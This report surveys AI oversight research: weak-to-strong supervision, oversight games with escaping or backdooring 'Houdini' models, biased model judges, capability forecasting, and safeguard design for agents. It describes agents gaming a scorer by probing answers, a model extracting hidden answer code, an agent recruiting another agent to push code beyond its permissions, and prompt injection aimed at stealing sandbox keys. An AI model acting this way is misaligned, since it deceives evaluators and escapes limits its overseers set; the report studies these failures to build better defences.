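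A team of AI agents at Anthropic achieved the highest published recovery. In *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher*, by Wen, Qiu and colleagues, a model with half a billion parameters (its adjustable numbers) supervised a student with 4 billion. Two researchers spent seven days tuning four existing methods for predicting which chatbot reply people prefer, and recovered 23% of the gap. Nine agents running on Claude Opus 4.6 then recovered 97% in five days, for about $18,000.

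The researchers next tried two of the agents' methods on new kinds of data. The best one worked on both mathematics and programming. The other worked on mathematics but failed on programming, because it relied on the student's untrained guesses, which were much worse there. They also used Anthropic's own training system to try a method on Claude Sonnet 4 that had recovered 78% of the gap with the small models. It improved the score by half a point, which could easily be chance, so the method's success on small models did not clearly carry over to a large one. Wen and colleagues suspect that they did not draw out enough of Sonnet's knowledge and that a better version might work.

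The agents also found ways to cheat. They could submit answers for scoring without limit, so some changed one answer at a time and watched the score to learn which was correct. On programming questions, they ran the code to see whether it worked, which made the weak supervisor irrelevant. The researchers had predicted none of these tricks. They reserved the mathematics and programming questions for checking finished methods, partly because the agents had found so many shortcuts on them. They recommend testing the agents' methods on entirely new data.

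### Rating the overseer and the overseen

An experiment with one supervisor and one student measures a single gap, but a developer also needs to know what happens as the gap grows. Engels, Baek and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight*, tried to find out by treating oversight as a game. One player, the Guard, tries to catch or prevent bad behaviour. The other, the Houdini, tries to get away with it. They used four games:

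- In Mafia, a group of villagers (the Guards) tries to work out which player is secretly eliminating them.
- In Debate, two Houdinis argue for opposite answers, and the Guard decides which is correct.
- In Backdoor Code, the Houdini hides harmful behaviour in a program, and the Guard inspects the code.
- In Wargames, the Houdini plays an AI trying to escape from a fictional company, and the Guard tries to stop it.

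Many different models played both roles. Engels and colleagues gave each model two Elo ratings per game, one as Guard and one as Houdini. The Elo system comes from chess and turns the difference between two ratings into a chance of winning:

P(Guard wins) = 1 / (1 + 10^((H − G)/400))

Here G is the Guard's rating and H is the Houdini's. If the two ratings are equal, the Guard wins half the time. If the Houdini is 400 points ahead, the Guard's chance of winning is 1/11, or about 9%. At 800 points it is 1/101, or about 1%.

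A model that does not exist yet has no rating in these games. Engels and colleagues therefore looked for a link between a model's rating in each game and its general ability, which they measured with ratings from Chatbot Arena, a website where people compare models' answers. They expected the line relating the two to be flat while models are too weak to understand the game, rise steadily as general ability grows, and level off once models play perfectly. Results from a simple counting game fitted this pattern. With such a line for each role, a developer can estimate how a stronger Houdini would do against today's Guards.

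The lines differed a lot between games. In Debate and Wargames, more capable models were better Guards but hardly better Houdinis. In Mafia, they improved in both roles, but faster as Guards. Backdoor Code was more worrying because capability helped Houdinis more than Guards. This was because stronger models more often wrote backdoors that worked, though these were no harder to spot.

Engels and colleagues also calculated whether a chain of overseers would help, as bootstrapping had in chess. A trusted model would oversee a slightly stronger one, which would then oversee the next, and every step would have to succeed.

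Suppose a Guard is 400 points ahead of a Houdini with the same general ability in some game, and each point of general ability adds one point in either role. Against a Houdini that is 400 points stronger in general ability, the Guard has a 50% chance of winning. Adding a model halfway between them creates two steps with a 76% chance each, so the chance that both succeed is 0.76², or about 58%. A third step lowers it to 56%. A chain helps only when the game already favours the Guard. If the Guard has no advantage to begin with, a single step succeeds 9% of the time and two steps succeed 6% of the time.

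The table gives their estimates for a final Houdini 400 points above the first Guard in general ability, using the best number of steps for each game.

| Game | Chance that oversight succeeds |
|---|---|
| Debate | 51.7% |
| Mafia | 13.5% |
| Backdoor Code | 10.0% |
| Wargames | 9.4% |

The Debate result is less reassuring than it looks, because a judge who guessed at random would be right half the time. The Wargames result is close to the plain formula's 9% by coincidence, since the 400 points in the table measure general ability, while the formula uses ratings in a particular game. All four estimates fall further as the gap grows.

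These estimates are rough. They assume that the fitted lines continue for stronger models and that a failure at one step does not affect the next. The games are also much simpler than real oversight, and the Houdinis misbehaved because the researchers told them to. There is also no record of practical use to compare the estimates with. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) reports no documented case of a leading developer using such oversight methods in production.

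### How much can a weaker judge save?

Developers also use models to grade other models, because expert grading is slow and expensive. They are most tempted to do this when a new model comes out, but the new model may be better than the judge. Dorner, Nastl and Hardt (2024) proved in *Limits to scalable evaluation at the frontier* that when the new model is better, using the judge can at best halve the number of trusted labels a developer needs.

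Judges can be badly biased. Suppose a judge grades models by comparing their answers with its own on 100 yes-or-no questions, of which it gets 80 right. Models A and B both get those 80 right, but A gets five more right and B gets 15 more. The judge marks these extra correct answers as mistakes because they differ from its own, so it scores A at 95 and B at 85 and ranks the worse model first.

Developers can correct for this by having experts grade a random sample of the same answers. Suppose the judge passes 90% of 10,000 answers. Experts also grade 200 of them, and on those the judge passes 88% while the experts pass 80%. The judge's pass rate is about 8 percentage points too high, so the corrected score is 82%. Having the judge grade another million answers would hardly make the corrected score more precise, because the size of the correction still depends on the 200 expert grades.

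How much the judge helps depends on ρ, the correlation between its grades and the experts'. Even unlimited judge grades can reduce the number of expert grades needed by a factor of at most 1/(1 − ρ²). Dorner and colleagues proved that ρ² cannot exceed one half if the judge is no more accurate than the model it grades, so the factor is at most two. With such a judge, a developer that would otherwise need 1,000 expert grades still needs at least 500.

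This is because such a judge makes at least as many mistakes as the model it grades. Suppose a model gets 900 of 1,000 answers right, and a judge grades 900 of those 1,000 answers correctly. In the best case, the judge catches all 100 wrong answers and its own 100 mistakes are all false alarms, so half of the 200 answers it flags are correct. Then ρ² is 0.44, and the developer needs about 560 expert grades instead of 1,000. If the judge instead misses 50 wrong answers and raises 50 false alarms, ρ² is only 0.20 and the developer needs about 800.

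The theorem applies under these conditions:

- Each answer is either right or wrong, and so is each of the judge's grades.
- Experts grade a random sample of the answers.
- The corrected estimate has to be unbiased, meaning correct on average.
- The judge agrees with the experts at least half the time, but no more often than the model is right.

Dorner and colleagues found the same limit for judges that give probabilities when developers use the standard correction. In their experiments on a multiple-choice exam and a chatbot test, judges that could only pass or fail an answer reduced the number of expert grades needed by less than half, except when strong models graded a much weaker one.

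The limit is looser when the judge is better than the model. A judge that makes half as many mistakes as the model could cut the number of expert grades needed to a quarter. Some work is also much easier to check than to do, so even a weak judge may be accurate enough to grade it. The theorem is about measuring a model, so it doesn't rule out a student learning to outperform its weak supervisor.

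Using a different company's model as the judge does not remove the bias. Goel and colleagues found that judges give higher scores to models whose mistakes resemble their own, even after accounting for accuracy. One judge from the Qwen family passed 71% of a small Qwen model's answers and 67% of a larger Llama model's, although the Llama model was more accurate on the multiple-choice version of the questions.

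### From a small gap to a larger one

These tests are most useful for finding methods that already fail. If people's ratings cannot bring out most of what a model knows when the gap in ability between the raters and the model is small, a developer has little reason to rely on ratings alone when the gap is large.

A good result on today's models is only limited evidence that a safety method will work on later ones. In the chess experiment, training a strong model on a weak model's answers worked fairly well when the gap in ability was small and hardly at all when it was large. A developer that had tested only the small gap would have been too optimistic about the large one. On the language questions, the method worked better as the gap grew, so results on one task can't reliably predict results on another. Monitoring a model's chain of thought worked well on the models of late 2025 but less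 well on some of their successors.

Researchers can get better evidence by setting aside a larger model until the method is finished. Burns and colleagues set aside GPT-4 and about half of the language tasks while developing their methods, and used them only for the final results. In later work on automated safety research, Anthropic developed a training method on one model, and it remained effective on a model 4.5 times larger. This is good evidence that a method can still work after a modest increase in size, but the next model may also differ in other ways.

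A good method can also look bad when tested on small models. The confidence method that worked well with the largest students did slightly worse than ordinary training when the students were smaller. Wen and colleagues found that most approaches using reinforcement learning failed on their small models, but think they might work on more capable ones. A developer that drops every method that fails on small models could discard some that would have worked on the next large model.

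Some tests require the new model but can be run before its main safety training. *When Can LLMs Learn to Reason with Weak Supervision?* (2026) studied reinforcement learning with little data, unreliable rewards or rewards that did not depend on correct answers. Some models learned skills that carried over to new problems, while others memorised their training examples. The best predictor of which would happen was whether a model's written reasoning supported its final answers before this training. A developer could check this in a new model before deciding how far to rely on weak supervision.

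All of these experiments depend on researchers knowing the correct answers. A developer would have no strong ceiling to compare with on work beyond human ability, and might not notice that a method had stopped working. Canavan and colleagues warn that such a failure could stay hidden until it causes a catastrophe. They did not test models that deliberately interfere with the method, as future models might.

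## Can a jump in capability be seen coming?

A safety method that works after a modest gain in ability may fail after a large one, so developers need some idea of how large the next gain will be. Forecasts of average progress across many tasks have been roughly right, but forecasts of when a model will gain a particular ability have been much less accurate.

### Cotra's forecasts

In January, Cotra forecast on the blog Planned Obsolescence that time horizons would reach 24 hours by the end of 2026. She started from METR's long-run trend, a doubling about every seven months, which implied a little under 20 hours, and raised her estimate because recent progress looked faster. She gave a one in five chance of less than about 15 hours and the same chance of more than about 40.

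Such a forecast depends almost entirely on the doubling time. The table starts from the 4.8 hours METR had measured for Opus 4.5 and extends that figure to the end of 2026 at three rates that METR has reported. METR published the two faster rates after Cotra made her forecast.

| Doubling time | Time horizon at the end of 2026 |
|---|---|
| 7 months (trend since 2019) | 18 hours |
| 131 days (trend since 2023) | 40 hours |
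| 89 days (trend since 2024) | 110 hours |

In March, after METR measured Opus 4.6 at about 12 hours, Cotra raised her January guess to over 100 hours. METR's November update put the best public models at about 40 hours. With less than a month of the year left, her January guess looks too low and her March guess too high, each by a factor of less than three. The comparison is rough because METR had changed its tasks in the meantime.

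*METR Time Horizons*, an analysis from early 2026, predicted that progress would slow back to seven-month doublings in 2026 or 2027, once reinforcement learning used so much computing power that developers could no longer expand it quickly. METR's November figure, a doubling every 3.6 months, shows no slowdown so far.

In December 2024, Cotra had also forecast benchmark scores for the end of 2025, and she overestimated nearly all of them. The exception was FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems. About a week after she registered her forecast, OpenAI announced that its o3 model had raised the best score from about 2% to 24%.

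### Mythos Preview

Anthropic announced Mythos Preview two months after releasing Opus 4.6. One analyst calculated that the company had made more than eight months of progress in that time. The calculation relies on Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks into one score.

The index uses item response theory, a method from educational testing that places models and benchmarks on a single scale:

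expected score = 1 / (1 + e^(−a(C − D)))

Here C is the model's capability, D is the benchmark's difficulty, and a sets how sharply scores rise with capability. A model whose capability equals a benchmark's difficulty scores 50%. Models don't all have to take the same benchmarks. If one model takes both an easy benchmark and a hard one, its two scores help show how much the benchmarks differ in difficulty. Researchers can then compare a model that took only the easy benchmark with one that took only the hard one.

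Anthropic's system card for Mythos Preview describes an index built from about 300 models and hundreds of benchmarks, most of them internal. Anthropic fitted one straight line to its best models' scores up to a chosen model and another from that model onward, then divided the second slope by the first. Progress had sped up by a factor of 1.86 to 4.3, depending on the model chosen. The highest figure comes from a second line fitted to only two models, Opus 4.6 and Mythos Preview. Most of the benchmarks were also too easy to place Mythos Preview precisely.

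The analyst converted the highest figure, 4.28 before rounding, into a time horizon:

1. Two months at 4.28 times the usual speed equal about 8.6 months of ordinary progress.
2. If the time horizon normally doubles every three months, 8.6 months contain about 2.86 doublings.
3. Opus 4.6 had a time horizon of 12 hours, and 12 × 2^2.86 is about 87 hours.

With the lowest factor, 1.86, the same steps give 28 hours. The analyst also estimated from Anthropic's chart that the two models were about eight points apart. That gap equals six months of progress at the old rate, which converts to about 49 hours. The estimates therefore range from 28 to 87 hours, and the analyst thought Mythos Preview was probably an outlier.

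*How Long Can Claude Mythos Work Alone?* (Donahue, 2026) used a similar index but reached a much lower estimate. It fitted a curve to 14 recent models that had both a capability score and a time horizon from METR, then extended the curve to Mythos Preview's score, which gave about 16 hours. Other curves, fitted to 19 models, gave estimates from 8 to 27 hours.

In May, METR put Mythos Preview at 16 hours or more, the most its tasks could reliably measure. That result is compatible with both Donahue's 16 hours and the analyst's 87. METR had also tested an early version of the model, and the version Anthropic gave to selected organisations in April was stronger, at least in cybersecurity.

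People inside Anthropic were much better placed to see the jump coming. Anthropic interviewed the staff involved and attributed the gains it could identify to research advances made without much help from AI. It did not publish the details because the research was commercially sensitive, so outsiders could not have included them in a forecast. The advances also did not improve every later model. Opus 4.7, released nine days after the announcement, was only about one point above the old trend line, while Mythos Preview was almost six points above it.

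### How much margin a test needs

A developer that tests a model relies on the result until the next test. In the meantime, the developer may train better models and engineers may find better scaffolds, so the result has to be far enough below the danger level to allow for both.

Suppose the time horizon doubles every d months. In t months it doubles t/d times, so it grows by this factor:

growth = 2^(t/d)

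| Time between tests | Growth at a 7-month doubling time | Growth at a 3.6-month doubling time |
|---|---|---|
| 3 months | 1.3 times | 1.8 times |
| 6 months | 1.8 times | 3.2 times |
| 12 months | 3.3 times | 10.1 times |

At the faster pace, a developer has to test every three months to keep the margin that testing every six months used to give. In 2024, Anthropic instead lengthened its interval from three months to six. The doubling time is uncertain. Metavert's *METR Benchmarking* reports that METR's fit for models since 2023 gives 129 days, with a 95% confidence interval of 104 to 158. That implies growth by a factor of 2.7 over six months, with a range of 2.2 to 3.4.

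Suppose a developer considers a 40-hour time horizon dangerous and tests every six months. At a 3.6-month doubling time, the horizon grows about 3.2-fold between tests, so today's model must be below about 12.6 hours to stay under 40 until the next test. If a better scaffold might double what a model can do, the limit falls to 6.3 hours. The developer should compare that limit with the top of the model's confidence interval. For Opus 4.6, the interval ran from 5.3 to 66 hours, so the model could have been below the limit or already past the danger level.

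If a new model is seven months ahead of the trend, a six-month interval contains 13 months of ordinary growth, a factor of 2^(13/3.6), or about 12, instead of 3.2. A developer that always kept a twelvefold margin would be prepared for such a jump, but when growth was ordinary it would have to introduce safeguards 13 months before any model needed them, and it would lose customers to less careful competitors in the meantime.

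### METR's six-month extrapolation

METR used this kind of reasoning in its report on GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, which OpenAI released in November 2025. METR measured the model's time horizon at 2 hours and 42 minutes and estimated how far OpenAI might get in the next six months if the trend continued.

METR resampled its data many times, and each sample gave a slightly different growth rate and starting point for OpenAI's models. METR also moved the starting date back 60 days, because OpenAI might have had an equally capable model internally before the release. For its worst case, it took a value higher than 97.5% of the results. This was 13 hours and 25 minutes by April 2026, about five times the measured value. METR judged that a model at that level would still be unlikely to automate AI research or survive on its own outside human control.

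OpenAI's public models stayed well below the limit. Donahue's table of METR's results gives 5.9 hours for GPT-5.2 and 5.8 for GPT-5.3-Codex. Smith reports about 5.7 hours for GPT-5.4 in April, when METR counts attempts to cheat as failures. But Anthropic's Opus 4.6 had come close to the limit by February, and Mythos Preview was above it in April. The forecast was right about OpenAI, the company it covered, but would probably have been wrong as a limit for the whole industry.

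Even that is uncertain, because METR changed its tasks in January. GPT-5.1-Codex-Max apparently scores about 3.7 hours on the new tasks, instead of 2.7. If METR's limit rises in proportion, it becomes about 18 hours, so a reading of "at least 16" does not show whether Mythos Preview passed it.

By June such a check had become nearly impossible. METR (2026) tested GPT-5.6 Sol, which cheated more often than any public model it had tested in the same scaffold. In one task, for example, the model extracted hidden source code that contained the expected answer. The estimated time horizon depended on how METR treated these attempts:

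| Treatment of cheating | Estimated time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Count it as failure (METR's usual method) | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Leave those attempts out | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count it as success | over 270 hours | – |

METR did not consider any of these numbers robust. It concluded that GPT-5.6 Sol was not far beyond other leading models, and based this partly on OpenAI's other benchmark scores and partly on the long-term trend. Relying on the trend is reasonable when the measurements fail, but it makes a break in the trend harder to notice.

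### Averages and particular abilities

Averages are easier to forecast because unusual results on single tests partly cancel out. Donahue checked the method by leaving out one model at a time and predicting its time horizon from the rest. The typical error for recent models was 9–11% with the combined capability score, compared with 28–73% with one benchmark at a time. The single-benchmark forecasts of Mythos Preview's time horizon ranged from 5 to 18 hours.

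A builder can't use an average to predict when a particular ability will arrive. METR (2026) reports that time horizons for using a computer by looking at the screen were 40 to 100 times shorter than those for software, a gap of 5.3 to 6.6 doublings. If both improve at the same rate, computer use would trail software by about 19 months for the smaller gap, doubling every 3.6 months, and by almost four years for the larger gap, doubling every seven months. A company planning an office assistant needs to know which estimate is closer to the truth, and the trend for software does not help much.

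Closely related abilities can also advance at different times. Anthropic had found that Opus 4.6 turned known flaws in the Firefox browser into working attacks only twice in several hundred attempts. Mythos Preview was far better at this. Whether it was also much better at finding flaws is less clear, according to Epoch AI's *Are Mythos’ cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026). Companies found many more flaws once they had the model, but they were also spending much more on the search. The maintainers of curl, a heavily checked data-transfer program, got one minor flaw and four false alarms from the model.

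New scaffolds are even harder to predict. In Donahue's table, Opus 4.5 achieved a 252-fold speed-up on Anthropic's kernel test, Opus 4.6 achieved 190-fold and Mythos Preview achieved 399-fold. A different scaffold more than doubled Opus 4.6's result, so it reached at least 380-fold. On this task, Opus 4.6 with the new scaffold did about as well as the next model, and did so two months earlier.

A scaffold can also make a model look weaker. In METR's rough comparison, GPT-5.1-Codex-Max had a time horizon of less than an hour in OpenAI's Codex scaffold and 2 hours and 42 minutes in METR's own. If time horizons double every 3.6 months, that difference equals at least five months of progress.

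### Are all doublings equally hard?

The safety-margin formula assumes that the time horizon keeps doubling at a steady rate. Nguyen and Fithian did not dispute that it has grown exponentially so far, but their study shows that equal multiples don't always represent equal gains in ability. They replaced METR's formula with a more flexible one:

log(p / (1 − p)) = α − β × f(log₂ t)

Here p is the chance of success, α is the model's ability, β is the same for every model, and t is the time the task takes a person. The function f converts human time into difficulty for AI. METR's method makes f a straight line. Nguyen and Fithian let f curve without ever decreasing, and tested the fit on groups of tasks they had left out of it. Both their versions predicted success better than the straight line on all 12 of their measures, although some of the differences were small.

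Because the curve is nearly flat between 2 and 30 minutes, a slight improvement in a model can move its time horizon through this range quickly. Builders who watched the time horizon while models were crossing this range would have overestimated how much the models were improving.

This hardly changes the estimates for the strongest models, but it matters for forecasts. METR's older suite had no tasks longer than about 30 hours, so its data don't show how difficulty changes beyond that point. If the curve has another flat stretch, say between 50 and 500 hours, models could cross it in a few months without an unusual research advance. If the curve becomes steeper, the time horizon could seem to stall while models keep improving.

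### Are the jumps partly artefacts of measurement?

Understanding AI argues that METR's chart, and Opus 4.6's position on it, did much to create the impression that progress was accelerating. There are good reasons to doubt the size of Opus 4.6's jump on the chart. METR (2026) refitted the data in several other reasonable ways, and most of them lowered the time horizons estimated for recent models, by up to 35%.

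One problem is that failures on very easy tasks can raise a model's estimated time horizon. If Opus 4.6 had passed every task shorter than 15 minutes, its estimate would have fallen from 12 hours to 9. Those failures make the fitted curve shallower, so it reaches a 50% chance of success at a longer task length.

The choice of tasks had an even larger effect. About 15% of METR's tasks are public. Leaving them out lowered the estimate for Opus 4.6 from 11 hours 59 minutes to 7 hours 11 minutes, while most other models' estimates changed by only 5–10%. Almost all of the drop came from a few machine-learning research tasks, including one that Opus 4.6 completed on every attempt and Opus 4.5 never had.

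The lower figure would remove most of the surprise, because it would put Opus 4.6 almost exactly on the trend. It is about 1.5 times the time horizon of Opus 4.5, which came out 73 days earlier. A doubling time of 131 days predicts growth of 2^(73/131) over that period, which is also about 1.5.

Opus 4.6's results at higher reliability also look ordinary. METR estimated that the task length at which a model succeeds 80% of the time rose only from 66 minutes for GPT-5.2 to 70 minutes for Opus 4.6, while the usual 50% time horizon doubled. A product that has to work most of the time would have gained little from switching to Opus 4.6.

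However, Opus 4.6 did solve the research tasks. Anthropic told METR that it had not trained the model on them, and the model is unusually good at repeatedly improving a program's speed or accuracy, which is what these tasks involve. METR suspects that the drop mainly shows how much a few tasks can affect the result. Leaving out the tasks a model does best gives a fairer average but hides a real strength, and AI developers care a great deal about research tasks.

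Faulty measurement can also hide a jump. At first, Mythos Preview seemed no better at cybersecurity than OpenAI's GPT-5.5. Some testers had used the weaker early version, and both models scored close to the maximum on many of the available tests. Epoch AI later combined about 15 cybersecurity benchmarks, including new and harder ones, into a separate index. On that index, the April version of Mythos Preview was about seven months ahead of the trend, with a 90% confidence interval of 3 to 13 months, while GPT-5.5 was about three months ahead. Epoch AI published this result on 11 June, nine weeks after Anthropic announced Mythos Preview.

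## How can scaffolds, tests and safeguards be built to survive a jump?

Nobody can reliably forecast the next jump, so some teams try to build software that will keep working after one. Anthropic uses two such designs every day: an agent service whose parts engineers can replace separately, and test sets that show whether a new model can replace an old one. It has published some measurements of both. Safety cases that lapse when one of their assumptions fails are still mostly proposals.

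### Replaceable parts

Managed Agents, Anthropic's hosted service for running agents, has three main parts. The session is an append-only log of everything that has happened. The scaffold runs the loop that calls the model and passes on its requests. The sandbox is where the model runs code and edits files.

At first, all three ran in one container, a sealed-off package of software on a server. If the container failed, the customer lost the session. Faults were also hard to find because a bug in the scaffold, a lost network message and a failed container all looked the same from outside. Engineers could not freely look inside because the container often held customers' data.

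The parts now communicate through a few fixed commands. To run a tool, the scaffold sends the tool's name and some input, and gets text back. The same command works whether the tool is a container, a phone or a game emulator. If a container fails, Claude gets an error message and can request a new one. If the scaffold crashes, a new copy reads the log and continues from the last event.

Anthropic compares this to an operating system. The same `read` command works on a disk from the 1970s and on a modern solid-state drive, because programs work with files and the operating system handles the hardware. Anthropic wants its commands to outlast today's scaffolds in the same way.

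The log in Managed Agents is a good example of planning for an unknown model. When a conversation gets too long, many scaffolds permanently delete or summarise parts of it, so their builders have to guess what the model will need later. Managed Agents keeps everything in the log, and the scaffold chooses what to show the model. If the next model needs a different selection, engineers can rewrite that part of the scaffold and still draw on the full record.

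The new design also made the service faster. Every session used to wait for its container to start, even if it never needed one, but now Claude requests a container only when it needs one. The median wait for the first output fell by about 60%, and the 95th percentile, the wait that only the slowest 5% of sessions exceed, fell by more than 90%.

Those figures don't measure how well the design copes with new models. Anthropic's best evidence on that is the failure of its old design, which used a single container because earlier models could not manage several environments at once. Later models could, and the single container then limited them. The new design allows any number of environments, but it is still built for models that store information, run code and receive results as text. It might not suit an agent that has to react to live video.

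The comparison with operating systems also has a limit. A new disk returns the same data as the old one, but a new model gives different answers and may use its tools in ways the old model never did. Fixed commands make a new model easy to connect, but they don't show that it works well or is safe.

### Keys the agent never holds

Anthropic moved the keys to customers' accounts out of the sandbox instead of limiting the keys and assuming the model couldn't misuse them. While the keys were inside, an attacker could hide instructions in a web page or file that Claude was likely to read, and needed only to persuade it to look around its sandbox. The attacker could then use the stolen keys to start new, unrestricted sessions.

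The keys for most outside services now stay in a secure store. Claude sends its request to a proxy, which fetches the right key, contacts the service and returns the result. For code projects, the system uses the key while setting up the sandbox, so Claude can download and upload code without handling the key.

An incident at Anthropic shows that an agent's access can be broader than its own permissions suggest. In *How Anthropic secures its AI-native software development lifecycle*, Clinton, the company's deputy chief information security officer, describes an agent that investigates faults in the company's services. It could read logs, write documents and post in company chat channels, but it could not change code. After a model upgrade, it messaged another Claude agent that could write code and asked it to push a fix. A human reviewer stopped the change. Clinton concluded that the company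 should set boundaries around access and actions, not around "what we believe a model can do".

Keeping keys out of reach would not have prevented this, because the agent never needed a key. The proxy has the same weakness, since an attacker who tricks Claude can still make it send a harmful request through the proxy, even though Claude can't steal a key it never sees. The design also assumes that the model can't break out of the sandbox or into the key store. That assumption is easier to test than a guess about everything a clever model might do with a limited key. However, no one, including Anthropic, has published figures on how many attacks the design prevents.

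### Tests that let a new model take over

Cat Wu of the Claude Code team told Willison that the main reason the team builds up its test set is to make each new model "a drop-in replacement". Before switching from Opus 4.8 to Fable, the team ran the whole set to check that Fable was better. Auto mode, which approves or blocks an agent's actions so that the user doesn't have to, has its own tests. These include traps designed by outside testers, such as files containing malicious instructions.

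Wu has good reason not to fully trust the tests of prompt changes. Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports* traces a month of complaints in spring 2026 to three changes in the software around the model.

One of the three came from preparing for a new model. Opus 4.7 tended to write too much, so the team added an instruction to keep text between tool calls to 25 words and most final replies to 100. Several weeks of internal testing showed no harm, and the instruction went out with the model on 16 April. After complaints, the team ran a broader set of tests, removing lines of the prompt one at a time. One test showed that the instruction lowered performance by 3% for both Opus 4.7 and Opus 4.6, and the team removed it on 20 April. The team now runs a broad set of tests on each model for every change to the prompt.

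Another change was supposed to delete Claude's old reasoning once, when a user returned after more than an hour. Because of a bug, Claude Code kept deleting reasoning on every later turn, so Claude lost the record of why it was doing things. Human and automated code reviews, several kinds of software tests, and Anthropic's own staff using the product all failed to catch the bug. The team needed more than a week to find the cause, and the bug affected users for 15 days.

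Anthropic later gave the faulty code to its automated reviewer. Given all the relevant code, the reviewer found the bug when running on Opus 4.7 but not on Opus 4.6. This is only one bug, but it shows how a check can improve without a redesign when a new model arrives.

### Replacing human review file by file

Anthropic has used such tests to hand over much of its code review to Claude. According to Clinton, Claude writes about 80% of the code the company adds to its products and systems, and people could not review it all fast enough. In March, Anthropic's *Bringing Code Review to Claude Code* (2026) announced that the company ran its automated reviewer on nearly every change.

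The Claude Code team took more than six months to hand some of its code review over to Claude. At first a person reviewed every change, and the team compared those reviews with Claude's. When Claude caught every issue in changes to certain files, the team stopped requiring human review for those files. People still review all changes to the core of the product, and the system prompt has an owner who must approve any edit. When a change causes an incident, the team improves the automated reviewer and adds the change to its test set, so that later versions have to catch it.

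Clinton describes similar precautions across the company. A new automated reviewer starts in shadow mode, where it comments on changes but a person decides. Security staff try to slip malicious changes past it. Once it can approve changes alone, people check a sample of its approvals, weighted towards riskier code.

Even if Claude catches all 30 known issues in a group of files, its true miss rate could be as high as about 10% (the upper end of a one-sided 95% confidence interval). The comparison also leaves out any issue that neither Claude nor the human reviewer noticed, which is why the incidents are useful.

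Anthropic estimates that its current automated checks would have caught about a third of the bugs behind past incidents on claude.ai, its chat website. All of those bugs got past the checks in place at the time, so catching a third of them is an improvement. But the estimate does not count bugs that human reviewers used to catch and Claude would miss. If the company tuned its checks on some of the same incidents, they will probably catch a smaller share of new bugs.

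Clinton also argues that several reviewers, each with a narrow task, won't share blind spots. That is doubtful if they all run on similar models, because Goel and colleagues found that capable models tend to make similar mistakes. Giving each reviewer different instructions may only partly fix this. When Anthropic launched the reviewer as a product, one commenter quoted by InfoQ (2026) objected that Claude would be reviewing code written by Claude.

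A code review costs $15 to $25 and takes about 20 minutes, so a company with 1,000 changes a month would pay $15,000 to $25,000 to review them all. Skipping review may cost more. Osmani's *Agentic Code Review* cites data from March 2026 in which the number of unreviewed changes rose by 31% and incidents per change more than tripled. Reviewers could not keep up, and teams with disciplined practices did no better than others.

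The software company Intercom had better results. Clinton reports that it approves 19% of its changes automatically and doubled its releases while downtime from faulty changes fell by 35%. Intercom chose which changes to approve automatically, whereas the teams in Osmani's data let reviews lapse without deciding to. Neither set of figures comes from a controlled experiment, and Intercom's result reflects well on the kind of tool Anthropic sells.

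### What ordinary software tests miss

Qwen Code had more than 300 software tests, but Ben Sghaier and colleagues found that none of them detected large changes in the agent's performance. Two releases passed every test, although one used 139% more tokens than the release before it and the other used 182% more.

A later release, which included a change to the code that translates the model's tool requests, solved 32.5% of the problems, down from 39.4%. This drop is less certain than the rises in token use. Each score comes from 50 problems attempted twice, and the two attempts had the same result about 88% of the time. By a rough calculation, chance alone would produce about one drop this large among the 34 comparisons between successive releases.

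The full experiment took 3,500 runs and several weeks of computing, or very roughly a day per release. A project that makes several changes a day can't run a test that long for every change. It could run a handful of problems each time and flag any large rise in token use, which would probably have caught both of the big increases. It could run the full test only for major releases and new models.

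### A worked example: five components

Suppose a company uses a coding agent to fix bugs in its online shop. Its engineers write down the assumptions about the model that each component relies on, then test those assumptions whenever a new model comes out.

| Component | Assumption about the model | Test at every release | What the result means |
|---|---|---|---|
| Planner that splits each job into steps | It loses track of long jobs | Fix 1,000 old bugs with and without the planner | Remove the planner if results are no worse |
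| Instruction to test the program after each edit | It doesn't check its work unless told to | Fix the same bugs without the instruction | Remove the instruction if results are no worse |
| Second agent that reviews finished changes | It makes mistakes that a reviewer would notice | Plant 40 bugs in finished changes | Improve the reviewer if it misses serious bugs |
| Monitor that reads the agent's reasoning | It writes down harmful plans | Ask the agent to break a rule secretly in 50 tasks | Add other checks if the monitor catches fewer cases |
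| Proxy that holds the key to the customer database | It can't break out of the sandbox to get the key | Have the strongest available model try to get the key 200 times | Fix the design if any attempt succeeds |

A new model fixes 82% of the old bugs with the planner and 83% without it, at two thirds of the cost, so the engineers remove the planner. Without the instruction to test the program, the success rate falls to 77%, so they keep the instruction. The reviewer finds 36 of the 40 planted bugs, and the four it misses are minor. The monitor catches 41 of the 50 rule-breaking tasks, down from 48 with the previous model, so the engineers add a check of the agent's commands. They keep the proxy even though none of the 200 attempts to get the key succeeds.

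The company needs 1,000 old bugs because detecting small effects takes a large sample. Suppose removing a component changes the outcome on one bug in ten, with fixes gained about as often as fixes lost. The 95% margin of error is then about 2 percentage points with 1,000 bugs but more than 4 with 200, so the smaller test could easily miss a drop like the 3% in Claude Code. If each run costs $2, testing the full agent and the two versions with a part removed costs 3 × 1,000 × $2 = $6,000 per new model. With a new model every month, that is $72,000 a year, which is a lot for a small company but may be less than it was wasting on the planner.

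Testing one removal at a time can also miss the effects of combined removals. Anthropic found that its limit on reply length caused harm in combination with other changes to the prompt. The engineers should therefore test the final version as a whole after removing several parts.

### Why a quiet safeguard may still be needed

In the worked example, the planner made no visible difference and nobody got past the proxy, yet the company removed only the planner. If that was a mistake, some repairs would fail, but the engineers would notice and could put the planner back. Wrongly removing the proxy could irreversibly expose every customer's data.

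The evidence is also different, because the engineers saw how the agent worked without the planner. A period with no known incidents while a safeguard is in place doesn't show what would happen without it. The model may never have tried anything harmful, the safeguard may have stopped it, or something harmful may have happened unnoticed.

Even if nothing goes wrong in n independent tasks, the true rate of harm could still be as high as about 3/n, with 95% confidence. After 1,000 tasks without an incident, that is 0.3%, or up to 60 incidents a month for a company that runs 20,000 tasks a month. The count has to start again with each new model, because the old record describes a different model. If Anthropic had stopped requiring a person to approve code changes because older models never asked each other for favours, it would have had no protection when an upgraded model did.

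Developers therefore have to search for failures. OpenAI tested its new monitoring system by recreating a few situations in which a model had taken actions it should not have. The new safeguards caught considerably more of these actions, and OpenAI judged the ones they missed to be minor. In one missed case, the model found that a resource was missing and searched other computers without a good reason. Such replays are useful, but they cover only what earlier models did, and the next model may do something new.

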